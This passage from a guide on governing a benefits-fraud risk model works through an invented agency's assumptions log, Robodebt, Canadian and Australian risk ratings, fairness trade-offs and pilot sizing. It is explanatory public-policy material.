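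*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, examined work closer to that of a benefits office. Its 1,400 participants, professionals in hiring and lending in Italy and Germany, were as likely to follow an AI system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

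The evidence on whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The problem may be deference to advice in general, in which case replacing the model with a senior colleague's judgement wouldn't solve it.

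Officials can also notice bad scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how staff screening child protection calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded when a software fault showed them wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, while the radiologists had only the image and the suggestion.

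*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance where people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it where the AI was better. Requiring people to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's also seems to help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that this reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, though participants liked it less.

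By these standards the invented agency is in a fairly good position. Its reviewers never see the score, and they read the whole file and can ask for documents, while the model uses a limited set of fields. The Colorado social workers who seemed to benefit from a risk score also had fresh information and were free to disagree. But the agency's reviewers know that the model chose every file in the queue, and nobody has tested how this affects their findings, so the log lists the evidence as "none".

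Government guidance is uneven on this point. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* sensibly asks whether people who check outputs have the expertise and information to do it well. But one of its remedies for poor accuracy is to tell users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk and must verify them. The toolkit rightly classes this as "transference", since the warning moves responsibility to the reviewer without making errors less likely. The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment framework* (2024) has a better question for a log: is the system's effect on its human operators known, and if not, how could the agency prepare for or monitor it?

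### Robodebt and the equal fortnights

Robodebt, an Australian debt recovery scheme, shows how much damage an untested assumption can do. It applied a fixed calculation, not a predictive model, to people's incomes, and the calculation relied on an assumption that was often false.

The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains that Australian benefit recipients report their income every fortnight, and their payment shrinks once that income passes a threshold. But the tax office had figures for the whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services (DHS) divided the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department then invited the person to rebut the inference that they had under-reported their income, and demanded repayment if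 they failed to.

A person might earn 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then lose the job and earn nothing in the other 13. This person claims benefits only while out of work and truthfully reports an income of zero. Their yearly income is 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | 2,000 dollars | 0 dollars |
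| Averaged income per fortnight | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| Benefit claimed | No | Yes |
| Apparent unreported income | None | 13,000 dollars in total |

The size of this debt depends on the income test. If a benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight, the calculation would produce an overpayment of 450 dollars a fortnight, or 5,850 dollars in total, for someone who had reported all their income correctly.

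Averaging gives the right answer for a person who earns the same amount all year. But people often need income support because their work is irregular or has stopped, so the assumption was least reliable for the people it was applied to. DHS could have tested the assumption on a few hundred old cases with payslips. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, warned about the averaging in 2017. In the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking that officials couldn't possibly have used averaging.

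A second assumption was that people who owed nothing would understand the letter, reply and still have their payslips, even for debts that went back to the 2010–11 tax year. The scheme relied on this because it treated a debt as confirmed if the claimant failed to disprove it.

In 2014, before the scheme started, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, obtained advice that averaging might be unlawful. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015 as part of one of the portfolio's 51 budget proposals, but the proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found these omissions "apt to mislead Cabinet".

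Outside checks didn't close the gap. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated the scheme and concluded that it was operating lawfully. The Royal Commission found that officials had first kept quiet about the 2014 advice, then handed it over with a false explanation while withholding the instructions the lawyers had based it on. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Commissioner Holmes' Revolution?*, campaigners requested an early policy document from February 2015, but the government refused under an exemption for Cabinet papers.

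The scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman records that on 19 November the government announced it would no longer raise debts from averaged tax data without other proof. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme's use of averaging had produced inaccurate results and had not complied with the law.

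The Australian financial regulator APRA (2024) summarises a recommendation that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include the legal advice. In the evidence column of its entry on legal authority, the agency likewise attaches the lawyer's opinion and the description of the process that the lawyer received, so that a reader can tell whether the opinion covers the process the agency built.

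An assumptions log would not have prevented everything that went wrong. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct and referred nobody for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court. Someone willing to mislead an investigator can also write a false log entry. But they would have to put a name next to it and cite a document as evidence, which any colleague could ask to see.

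### Which assumptions to test first

The agency can't test all seven assumptions thoroughly before launch, so it starts with the ones it knows least about and that would do the most harm if false.

Numerical assumptions are the easiest to compare. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero advises analysts to raise and lower each important input by 5%, 10% and 20%, and then to stress-test the model with changes of 50% and 100%. The agency tests a 20% change for the worse in three of its figures.

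| Change | Overpayments found | Correct claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 3,200 | 20.0% |
| Base rate falls to 4% | 640 | 3,234 | 16.5% |
| Recall falls to 32% | 640 | 3,200 | 16.7% |
| False positive rate rises to 10.1% | 800 | 3,840 | 17.2% |

Of the three changes, the rise in false positives is the worst for claimants. It sends another 640 people with correct claims into the queue, while the other two changes add 34 at most. It also brings the number of flags to 4,640, which is more than the staff can review. An agency that ranked its assumptions by their effect on precision would put this one last, because all three changes reduce precision by about the same amount and this one reduces it the least.

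An assumption that is either true or false, such as the agency's legal authority for the project, can't be varied by a percentage. The owner instead has to judge how likely it is to fail and how bad the result would be. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* can help with this. It provides five bands of likelihood, from under 5% to over 80%, and five levels of impact, and the user multiplies the two scores. However, multiplying can rank a critical assumption too low. Legal authority would score 5 (1 for likelihood times 5 for impact), while a moderate nuisance that is moderately likely would score 9 (3 times 3). Yet a lawyer can check legal authority in a few days, and its failure would undo the whole project. The agency therefore also considers how much effort each test takes, and starts with the easy tests of potentially disastrous assumptions, whatever their score.

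Legal authority therefore comes first on the list. The assumption that reviewers close valid claims that were flagged comes second, because no evidence supports it and a wrong finding costs a claimant money. The entry on data comes last, because 500 time stamps already support it.

The agency can use files it already has to test whether the model's flag influences reviewers. In the random sample, the model flagged 80 claims that two experienced reviewers had found to be in order. The head of training gives each file to two other reviewers, telling one that the model flagged it and the other that someone picked it at random. The 160 readings take the team about two weeks. If reviewers record more overpayments when they believe the model chose the file, the flag itself is causing some of those findings. The test is too small to detect a slight effect, but it would detect one as large as the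 one Dratsch and colleagues found among radiologists.

If the effect is large, the agency has a strong reason to mix random claims into the queue, and would then have to recalculate the forecast of 800. If the effect appears only after launch, the agency reopens the record because the assumption has failed.

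## Rating the level of risk

The fictional agency now has a forecast and a list of the assumptions behind it. In part 5 of the record, it gives the model a risk level, which determines how much review, explanation and human involvement the model needs.

In Canada, for example, a guide by the Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review at Levels II to IV, but not at Level I. The original 2019 version of the Canadian directive required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but let a system at Level I or II decide without direct human involvement. In Australia, a high rating requires a board or senior executive to govern the use. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* also requires the agency deploying the system to report the use centrally and review it at least every 12 months. A rating that is too low therefore deprives claimants of safeguards.

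### Canada's points

In Canada's scored questionnaire, risk questions cover what could go wrong, and mitigation questions cover the safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives these maximums:

| Part | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
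| Data | 16 | 55 |
| All risk questions | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation questions | 41 | 77 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the points from the risk questions.
2. Add up the points from the mitigation questions. If they come to at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, deduct 15% from the risk score.
3. Divide the result by 169.
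4. Look up the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Suppose a system scores 90 points on the risk questions. With few safeguards, it is at Level III:

90 ÷ 169 = 53.3%

With 62 mitigation points, it drops to Level II:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5

76.5 ÷ 169 = 45.3%

With 61 mitigation points, the model would have stayed at Level III, so the 62nd point lowers the risk score by 13.5 points. The published table also has small gaps between levels. For example, a score of 85 or 86 points falls between 50% and 51%, which the table doesn't assign to any level.

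The deduction is the same whatever the safeguards protect against. Good privacy measures can lower the score of a system whose main danger is an irreversible decision. An agency can earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because the other safeguards are worth up to 67 points and it needs only 62. Rewarding safeguards gives teams a reason to add some they might otherwise omit because the directive doesn't require them. But the risk level determines which safeguards are compulsory, so a team that adds many optional ones may no longer be required to adopt the one that matters most for its system.

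Treasury Board officials decide how many points a question is worth by comparing its importance with that of the others, as Kaye explains in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024). A system with the worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions, and no points anywhere else, would score 52 of 169, or 31%. That is Level II, which the tool defines as "moderate impact". No real system would score zero on everything else, but a severe effect on people can be obscured by a total in which data questions count for slightly more than impact questions.

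### When nobody knows the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. Suppose the system with 90 points has some risk questions that its team can't answer, and the true answers would add 6 points to the lowest options. The team then calculates:

84 ÷ 169 = 49.7%

The system is again at Level II, this time without any additional safeguards. Its team reached that level through ignorance, while another team would reach it with safeguards worth 62 points.

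The instruction is sensible for mitigation questions, where the lowest option means that a team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For risk questions, however, the lowest option treats an unknown risk as a low one. This may do little harm at the start of the design phase, when a team can't know everything and will complete the questionnaire again before launch. But the instruction also applies to the second round, when the answers still missing are probably the hardest to get.

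Australia has the opposite rule: the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells assessors to choose the higher rating if they are uncertain or disagree. A Canadian team can follow Canada's instruction and still show its uncertainty by calculating the score twice, once with the lowest-scoring options and once with the highest. In the example, it would write "84 to 90 points, Level II or III" and apply the Level III safeguards until it has the answers.

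A published Canadian assessment covers a case fairly close to the invented agency's. Canada's employment department uses a model to sort older benefit claims that may need recalculating. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model give a risk score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and Level I, so the directive required no peer review and no notice to clients. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, which limits the harm, but only for people who know to ask.

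A score of 30 would be 18% of today's maximum, which is also Level I. But the department may have answered an older questionnaire. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. Readers who compare published scores from different years need to know the maximum for each.

### The invented agency on Australia's matrix

Australian assessors rate each risk on a list separately, choosing a likelihood and a consequence and looking up the rating in a grid. The current tool dates from December 2025 and replaced a 2024 pilot. The grid here comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's pilot *Threshold assessment*, and the percentages come from the pilot's *Risk consequence rating advice*. An agency rating a real system should take both from the current template.

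| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% and above) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (under 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

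Assessors now start with the inherent risk, which is the risk before the agency adds any new safeguards. In the pilot, they took planned safeguards into account from the start, so they had to judge the risk and the safeguards at the same time. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* concludes that this made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely. In the survey after the pilot, 43% of responses named the risk assessment as particularly challenging.

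The invented agency begins with harm to individuals. It expects to put 3,200 people with correct claims through a review each year, so the likelihood is "almost certain". For the consequence, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* defines minor harm as "isolated incidents mildly affecting the public" and moderate harm as "noticeable negative effects on the public". The head of reviews argues for "minor" because most reviews end without any change to the payment. The advice team argues for "moderate" because 3,200 cases a year are hardly isolated and some reviewers may find debts that don't exist. Following the rule for disagreements, the agency chooses "moderate", which makes the rating high, whereas "minor" would have made it medium.

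The agency could also have reached a medium rating by mistakenly using the likelihood of harm to a single claimant. A claimant whose claim is in order has an 8.4% chance of being flagged, which falls in the "unlikely" band. But the bands describe whether the harm will occur in the foreseeable future, and across all the agency's claimants it certainly will.

The agency rates the other seven risks in the same way.

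| Risk | What could happen | Likelihood | Consequence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to services | Some claimants can't find their documents in time | Almost certain | Minor | Medium |
| Discrimination | The model flags correct claims from some groups more often | Possible | Moderate | Medium |
| Stereotyping | Staff start to regard self-employed people as suspect | Possible | Minor | Medium |
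| Harm to individuals | 3,200 people go through needless reviews, some with a wrong finding | Almost certain | Moderate | High |
| Privacy | Officials who don't need the scores can see them | Likely | Minor | Medium |
| Security of the data | An outsider gets into the claims data | Unlikely | Major | Medium |
| Security of the system | Someone uses a software flaw to change scores | Unlikely | Minor | Low |
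| Reputation | Newspapers report on the needless reviews | Possible | Moderate | Medium |

The overall rating is high because it is set by the highest single rating. Averaging the ratings would have given medium. Using the highest rating keeps low ratings from diluting a high one, as they can in the Canadian sum, and shows the responsible owner which risk to work on first.

The discrimination rating is the least informative. The agency hasn't yet compared how often the model flags correct claims from different groups, so "possible" is a guess. If the consequences are moderate, the rating is medium for any likelihood from 5% to 90%. If they are major, "possible" is enough for a high rating. The agency therefore needs to find out how much worse the model treats some groups, which matters more for this rating than a better estimate of the likelihood.

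Another weakness of the guidance table is that its descriptions of milder consequences often include a quick remedy, such as "corrective measures minimise their impact" for minor discrimination. An assessor might choose "minor" because the team plans to correct mistakes quickly, even though the rating is supposed to leave out new safeguards. The agency avoids this by listing the remedies it already has. It counts appeals, for instance, but not second readings of closed files, which it will introduce with the model.

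It then rates the harm again with the new safeguards in place, such as the block on payment changes without a written finding. None of the safeguards reduces the number of needless reviews, so the likelihood stays at "almost certain". If wrong findings turn out to be rare, the consequence could fall to "minor" and the residual risk to medium. The assumptions log has no evidence for that yet, so the residual rating stays high until the 160 test readings are finished.

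### Rating each right separately

In the EU, a public body that assesses a high-risk system must consider its effects on fundamental rights. A single score is poorly suited to this because good data security doesn't compensate someone who has unlawfully lost a benefit. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero has developed a method that rates each right separately and doesn't average the results. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a methodology for research projects that seek EU funding. It appeared under the European Commission's name in May 2026 as expert advice and isn't official EU guidance, though Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act.

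Catalonia's data protection authority has a form for this kind of assessment, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which also covers the data protection assessment. For each right, the assessor works through these judgements:

1. Probability: how probable is the harm?
2. Exposure: how many of the people concerned could it reach?
3. Likelihood: combine probability and exposure.
4. Gravity: how serious would the harm be for those it reaches?
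5. Effort: how hard would it be for them to overcome the harm and reverse its effects?
6. Severity: combine gravity and effort.
7. Overall impact: combine likelihood and severity.

In the last step, "overall" refers to a single right. The assessor then plans measures for that right and repeats the steps for the next one.

The fictional agency rates the risk to the right to social assistance, where the harm is that a claimant repays money they don't owe. Nobody knows the probability yet, so the agency enters "high" for now. Exposure depends on which group the agency counts. It uses the false positive rate of 8.4%, because anyone with a correct claim could be flagged, and also records that 80% of reviews are needless. The gravity is high for a person living on benefits.

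Effort is the most useful of these judgements because it separates harms that look the same in a table of wrong findings. One claimant appeals and gets the money back within eight weeks, having lost some time and sleep. Another borrows at high interest to repay the agency and still owes the lender after winning the appeal. The agency can prevent this kind of debt by collecting nothing until the appeal is over. Nobody had suggested this safeguard when the agency filled in the Australian grid.

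The agency rates the risk to the right to data protection as low because only two analysts can read the scores. On a scale from 1 to 4, averaging a 4 for social assistance and a 1 for data protection would give 2.5, which wrongly suggests a moderate risk to both. Separate ratings make it clear that only social assistance needs more work.

The method produces a separate rating for each right, which is less convenient for a government that wants to attach fixed duties to risk levels. The government could let the worst-rated right set the level, much as Australia does with its risks. Separate ratings also can't settle conflicts between rights. To test whether the model treats ethnic minorities worse, the agency might have to collect data on ethnicity, which would improve protection against discrimination but interfere more with people's privacy. Somebody has to decide whether that interference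 is justified and give reasons.

### How far to trust a rating

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox calculated the size of a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its consequence, then examined how often a matrix would rank two risks correctly. Typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs. The matrices gave very different risks the same rating, and sometimes gave the smaller risk the higher rating.

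Both errors are easy to produce with the Australian grid. A major harm is a medium risk at a likelihood of 1% and also at 30%, although the second is thirty times as likely. To get the order wrong, take two events that both count as major:

| | Likelihood | People harmed if it happens | Expected number harmed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 30% | 1,000 | 300 | Medium |
| Event B | 31% | 400 | 124 | High |

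Event A is more than twice as bad as event B on average, but an agency that followed the ratings would deal with event B first.

Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe. Benefits agencies often face this pattern. Needless reviews are common and mostly bearable, while a large false debt is rare and can ruin someone. An agency shouldn't use a matrix to decide which of these harms to spend safeguard money on. It can usually compare them better by estimating how many people each would affect and what would happen to them.

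Points have a similar problem, because they don't correspond to any quantity of harm. The scores of 49.7% and 53.3% in the Canadian example are point totals divided by 169, so the difference between them doesn't measure a difference in harm. Nobody has shown that a system at 50% is twice as dangerous as one at 25%.

Another concern is that, in both countries, the project's own side normally completes the assessment. A higher level means more work for it, which gives it an incentive to choose a lower one. The American agencies that reclassified their systems as not high-impact had the same incentive. Teams can also misjudge the level in good faith. Early Canadian assessments often came from IT departments, and Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the tool, told Kaye that technical experts without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to complete them. In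 Deshaies's experience, assessments are better when lawyers and specialists in the subject take part.

New South Wales has tried to leave its agencies less discretion. iTnews's *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that the state replaced "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a method that sets the level of oversight automatically and could take less than half an hour instead of days. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* adds that an agency can't complete the assessment and then decide for itself that nothing further is needed, and that systems with a high or critical rating go to a review committee. The agency still supplies the answers, though, so it can underestimate its system's risk.

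Defenders of ratings reply that ratings are quick, that they let a central office compare hundreds of systems, and that the alternative is usually an official's unstated judgement. The last point is the strongest, because an official who thinks a benefits model is harmless may never say why, but one who has to choose between "minor" and "moderate" gives colleagues a rating they can dispute. Cox, too, advised using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements in them.

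There is some evidence that the exercise helps. Nearly two-thirds of respondents to the Australian pilot survey said the draft tool had helped them identify risks that their existing processes would have missed. However, the respondents came from 21 agencies that had volunteered, most tested only simple, low-risk uses, and not everyone answered. The survey also can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the ratings. For example, a team might find a new risk because somebody asked about access for disabled people, and would have found it without a grid. Ratings are also less comparable than they look, because changing the questionnaire or the unit of likelihood can alter the result for the same system.

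A public body can reasonably use a risk rating to set the minimum safeguards for a system. But the rating is a poor basis for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, because "medium" leaves out the 3,200 needless reviews and the 1,200 missed overpayments.

### What to write beside the rating

Most official forms leave little room to give reasons. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the Canadian immigration department's system for sorting visa applications, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in its published assessment called for a longer written explanation. A reader learns which boxes the department ticked but little about how officials use the system or whom it affects.

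Australia's tool is better in this respect. The Digital Transformation Agency tells assessors to explain each rating and document the key assumptions or evidence. For every risk initially rated medium or high, assessors also list the safeguards and explain how these changed the residual rating.

The invented agency completes part 5 with these entries:

| Item | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Method | Australian matrix, grid and likelihood bands of 2024, consequence table of 2025 |
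| Inherent rating | High, because of harm to individuals |
| Event and unit | People with correct claims go through a review; likelihood for the whole agency over one year |
| Evidence | The model flagged 80 of 950 correct claims in the random sample |
| Unknown | Whether the flag influences reviewers; whether the model treats groups differently |
| Disagreement | Head of reviews: "minor", overall medium; advice team: "moderate", overall high; higher rating used |
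| Existing safeguards | Reviewers read the whole file; claimants can appeal |
| New safeguards | Block on payment changes without a finding; hidden scores; second readings; no collection during an appeal |
| Residual rating | High; medium if the 160 test readings show that reviewers rarely record false debts |
| Who rated it | Head of reviews, advice team, a lawyer and the monitoring analyst; the developers supplied figures but did not vote |

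Recording the event and the unit lets someone outside the team repeat the rating in a few minutes. The entry on disagreement is especially useful to that person because it shows that the overall level depended on the choice between two words. The entry on unknowns shows which ratings could change. If the agency later finds that the model flags correct claims from self-employed people twice as often as those from employees, the assessor can return to the line on discrimination and check whether "moderate" is still right.

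## Setting performance limits and stop conditions

With a high rating, the invented agency must watch its model closely. It decides separately when to switch the model off, in part 6 of the record, which covers limits and stop conditions.

The agency sets performance limits and stop conditions before it has any results from real use, because a disappointing figure is easy to explain away once a model is running. Suppose reviewers find overpayments in 13% of flagged claims instead of the expected 20%. The developers may point out that the checklist achieved only 12%, the director may mention the contract and the training, and they may all agree to wait another quarter. If the agency has already decided to switch the model off when precision falls below 15%, the model stays off while they discuss why it fell.

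| Kind of limit | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 15% of flagged claims contain an overpayment |
| Differences between groups | No group's false positive rate is more than 1.25 times that of everyone else |
| Volume | At most 4,000 flags a year; the owner suspends the model if 500 flagged claims are waiting or an appeal is over twelve weeks old |
| Population | New claims only, except those from terminally ill people and those on the trial form |
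| Time | Twelve months from launch, after which nobody uses the model without a new test |
| Input data | No scoring on a night when more than 2% of the values in any field are missing |

The limit on input data is easy to forget because software rarely stops when data are missing. It often fills the gap with an estimate, such as the average, and produces a score that looks like any other. Some groups may also have more missing data than others. Weerts (2026) observes in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, that small landlords and childminders often can't supply data as professionally as large organisations, so their clients may face more checks.

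### What a needless review costs

So far the agency has set its threshold to match the 4,000 reviews its staff can do in a year, but that may be more reviews than they should do.

Let B be the value of reviewing an overpaid claim and C the cost of reviewing a correct one. If a claim has a probability p of being overpaid, a review is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

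p × (B + C) > C

p > C ÷ (B + C)

With B = 900 and C = 100, the agency should flag claims with a probability above 10%. With C = 300, the threshold rises to 25%.

These two costs can differ solely because officials value a claimant's trouble differently. Suppose every review takes staff time worth 60 and stopping an overpayment is worth 960, so B is 900. When a claim is correct, the agency loses the 60 and the claimant loses an afternoon and perhaps some sleep. If an official values the claimant's trouble at 40, C is 100. If another values it at 240, C is 300.

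To see how much this matters, suppose the developers estimate how many overpayments each part of the queue contains, starting with the highest scores.

| Flagged claims | Overpaid | Net value if C = 100 | Net value if C = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1,000 | 350 | 250,000 | 120,000 |
| Next 1,000 | 200 | 100,000 | −60,000 |
| Next 1,000 | 140 | 40,000 | −132,000 |
| Lowest 1,000 | 110 | 10,000 | −168,000 |
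| All 4,000 | 800 | 400,000 | −240,000 |

At a cost of 100, the agency should review all four groups. At a cost of 300, it should review only the top 1,000. That would find 350 overpayments, fewer than the checklist does, but would put 650 people with correct claims through a review instead of 3,200. The choice of cost figure affects claimants more than most of the developers' technical choices do, and testing cannot determine what the figure should be.

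The ratio of B to C is therefore a policy judgement, and the responsible owner has to record it as one, with the reasons. The owner sets C at 100 because payments continue during a review and the agency collects nothing during an appeal. The owner also records that this choice depends on reviewers rarely recording false debts, and that the 4,000 reviews would only break even if C were 225. Any threshold the agency sets implies a value for C, even if the agency refuses to state one, so this judgement is unavoidable even though some people will object to adding a claimant's worry to the agency's money at all.

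The formula works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the claims it scores at 10% are overpaid. Otherwise the score only ranks the claims, and the developers have to find out how often claims near the threshold are overpaid.

The same calculation helps to justify the 15% floor. Reviews are worthwhile on average above 10%, but the checklist already achieves 12%, so a model that does no better than 15% offers little in return for its costs and risks.

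### Who receives the wrong flags

When the agency rated the risk of discrimination, it did not settle whether the model flags correct claims from some groups more often than from others. With help from the national statistics office, the monitoring analyst now compares claimants born abroad with everyone else in the random sample of 1,000 claims. The table scales the results up to a year, with the number of wrong flags rounded to the nearest 50.

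| | Born abroad | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims | 600 | 1,400 |
| Overpaid and flagged | 240 | 560 |
| Correct claims | 7,600 | 30,400 |
| Correct but flagged | 950 | 2,250 |
| Recall | 40% | 40% |
| Precision | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 7.4% |

People born abroad who make correct claims are 1.69 times as likely to be reviewed as other people who make correct claims, which is above the limit of 1.25.

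The supplier could reply that the model is fair, because a flag is right one time in five whoever the claimant is. Northpointe made a similar defence of COMPAS when journalists at ProPublica accused the tool of bias. As *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) recounts, the company argued that calibration was the better criterion and showed that COMPAS met it. The supplier's figures and the agency's are both correct, because the four quantities are tied together:

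false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

If recall and precision are the same in both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives the only two exceptions, which are equal base rates and a model that separates the two outcomes perfectly. Here the base rates are 7.3% and 4.4%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits this result to Alexandra Chouldechova, who published it in 2017.

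An agency therefore can't safely promise to meet every fairness measure. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes a partial solution that requires calibrated scores but equal error rates in the flags based on them. This would do little for the agency's claimants, because nobody reviews them by score and the flags still couldn't have both equal precision and equal error rates.

The choice of fairness measure must depend on what a flag does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. The agency's model resembles the screening test, but a second look in medicine usually helps the patient, while a benefit review burdens people who have done nothing wrong. The agency therefore chooses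 equal false positive rates.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, makes a serious argument against this choice. It rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness because a calibrated model will produce unequal rates whenever base rates differ, even if it applies the same standard to everyone. It adds that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups, so equal false positive rates would require very different standards for the two sexes. An unequal rate therefore isn't proof of unfair treatment. But claimants born abroad still bear more of the needless reviews, and the agency can reasonably want to limit that whatever the cause.

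The law doesn't set a numerical threshold. Software developers often borrow the American four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates in employment. The inverse of four-fifths is 1.25. Weerts explains that the rule doesn't apply in the Netherlands and isn't enough to prove or disprove discrimination even in the United States. Under Dutch and EU law, a neutral practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group needs an objective justification, however small the gap. The practice must pursue a legitimate aim by suitable and necessary means. A less unequal alternative can count as reasonable even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well. The agency's 1.25 is therefore an internal warning threshold and gives the agency no legal protection.

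### Repairing the gap

A higher threshold for claimants born abroad would be the quickest fix, but the agency would then be using origin explicitly to decide whom to review, which Dutch equal treatment law allows only in a few exceptional cases. It also would not address the cause. Weerts distinguishes between a model that predicts less well for one group and an outcome that is recorded more often for one group, which may reflect real inequality or faulty labels. More training data might improve poor predictions, but if past reviewers were harsher on people born abroad, it would only repeat their error.

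The agency's developers suspect one input, the number of addresses a claimant has had in three years. People born abroad move more often, and nobody can give a good reason why moving should lead to overpayments. The developers retrain the model without this input and test it again on the random sample.

| Random sample | Born abroad | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid and flagged | 6 of 15 | 14 of 35 |
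| Correct but flagged, old version | 24 of 190 | 56 of 760 |
| Correct but flagged, new version | 19 of 190 | 61 of 760 |

The new version finds as many overpayments as the old one, and its false positive rates are 10% and 8%, just inside the limit. As the identity implies, it is no longer equally precise in both groups. A flag is now correct 24% of the time for people born abroad and 19% for everyone else.

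Part of the improvement comes from flagging five more correct claims by everyone else. A limit on a ratio always allows this. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 50% of one group and 30% of the other have the predicted outcome. Lowering the second group's threshold makes both false positive rates 26.9%, but only because the model wrongly flags more people in the second group. The agency's other limits, 4,000 flags and a precision of at least 15%, prevent the model from wrongly flagging more than 3,400 people a year.

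The agency records which measure it chose and why, which measures the model doesn't meet and by how much, and which groups it couldn't test. It states each gap as both a difference and a ratio, because the gap between 10% and 8% sounds small as "two percentage points" and large as "25% more". The responsible owner signs this entry. Several of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed felt that they shouldn't be making such choices, and had the impression that organisations sometimes left too much to developers.

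### What a pilot can establish

The repair rests on a handful of claims that the developers had already examined, so the agency plans a pilot. Its first idea is to stop after 200 flagged claims, which takes less than three weeks. If reviewers find 40 overpayments, precision is 20%, and the 95% interval is:

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 200) = 0.20 ± 0.055

The true precision could plausibly lie between about 14.5% and 25.5%, so even a pilot with exactly the result the agency hopes for can't confirm that the model meets the 15% floor. The pilot could show that the model beats the checklist's 12%, and it would show whether the letters are clear and the block on payment changes works. If the true precision is 20%, the agency needs about 500 flagged claims, or six weeks, to have a four in five chance of confirming that the model meets the floor.

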